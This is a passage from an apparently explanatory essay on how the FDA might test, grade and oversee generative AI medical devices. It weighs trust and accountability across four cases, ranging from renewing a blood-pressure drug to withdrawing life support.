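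Developers would first run benchmark tests, which resemble a doctor's board exams. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten things to measure, including how the system handles missing information and whether it stops for a human before irreversible actions. Sending too many or too few people to the emergency room would count against the system. Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic settings, for example by running the system silently alongside ordinary care, trying it with actors posing as patients or, for some devices, conducting a randomized trial.

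The benchmarks would also cover empathy and coercive language, so a system could score well by sounding like a caring doctor. On Baier's account, this wouldn't show that it had any goodwill.

When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the system with a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". A system as good as the median clinician would be a big improvement for the neighbor, who has no doctor to see, but a step down for a patient whose doctor is excellent. So the same test result could justify letting the system work alone in one town but not in another.

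The FDA also asks whether to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches patients in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, welcomes this idea because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would predict. But the first patients would bear more of the risk. They should know this and have an easy way to claim compensation.

The FDA says its discussion paper is not even draft guidance and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices or how much evidence each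 level of risk requires, and says formal policy could be years away.

Public comments closed on October 19. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported grading AI systems by their autonomy and consequences, but warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance.

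The alternatives protect different things, and several of them could operate together:

| Option | Effect on trust | Effect on accountability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse AI | Keeps human care for patients who want it | Little, if the patient accepts AI | Needs available, affordable clinicians |
| Disclosure | Stops patients trusting a human judgment that nobody made | Shows patients what to ask about | Offers no alternative by itself |
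| Oversight graded by risk and evidence | Makes reliance safer | Names a person for the riskiest decisions | May misjudge which cases are risky |
| Licensing | Gives patients evidence of competence | Can assign liability and allow suspension | May suggest duties that software can't have |

### Four decisions

#### Renewing a blood-pressure drug

Wachter expects AI to take over managing blood pressure day to day, perhaps with a doctor for complicated cases. Patients can measure their own blood pressure at home, and a doctor can usually correct a poor dose before it does lasting harm. Many patients already get renewals without talking to anyone, so there is often little relationship to protect. Here the trust argument adds very little to the safety argument, which is about whether the system asks about dizziness and overdue kidney tests. Testing, audits and a way to reach a clinician would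 be enough if the results were good.

#### Reading a screening scan

Most women never meet the radiologist who reads their mammogram. Requiring a human reader would therefore do almost nothing for the patient-clinician relationship, although some women might find it reassuring. Safety is still a good reason to keep radiologists involved, since AI alone hasn't reliably outperformed them, but that reason would disappear if the evidence changed. Rodriguez's disclosure rule fits this case well. A right to refuse AI would also be fairly easy to provide, because a radiologist can read one more scan without taking over the patient's care.

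#### Telling someone she has cancer

By this point the diagnosis may be certain, so a more accurate system wouldn't help. The patient needs someone who can see that she has stopped listening, answer her questions and stay with her for a while. The FDA's activity scale would miss much of this, because it ranks information that directs no action as the least risky kind of output. Clinician review wouldn't guarantee her that person either, since a doctor could approve the wording and let the software send the message.

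The trust argument is strong here, but it supports a right to a prompt conversation, not a ban on AI or a requirement that a clinician check it. Many American patients already read test results online before their doctor calls, and some would rather learn bad news alone. Preferences may also differ by country. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found different moral attitudes to AI in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. It calls for regulators to study what varied groups of patients want, including people who don't belong to advocacy groups. Until regulators have done that, hospitals could offer everyone the conversation and let patients decline it.

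#### Withdrawing life support

The trust and accountability arguments are strongest for this decision because it is irreversible, the patient usually can't speak for herself, and her family will have to live with it. Accurate predictions can't settle what she would have wanted. Bisson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment. An AI that recommends comfort care overrides his wishes, but one that gives him the treatment may hasten his death.

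They also recall that during the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors sometimes withdrew life-sustaining treatment from one patient to improve another's chances. They worry that an AI making such choices could come to favor whatever costs less. A family needs to be able to trust that the hospital isn't ending treatment to free a bed, and to question the person who recommended ending it.

Evidence of accuracy is also unusually hard to get. If a system predicts that a patient won't recover and doctors then withdraw life support, she will probably die whether or not the prediction was right. A system could therefore have an excellent record partly because its mistakes were counted as correct predictions, which makes it risky to give it authority based on that record.

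The objection about access is weak here, because intensive care patients already have doctors and the decision can usually wait until a doctor has talked to the family. A law could reasonably require a named clinician to make the recommendation, discuss it with the family and record the reasons.
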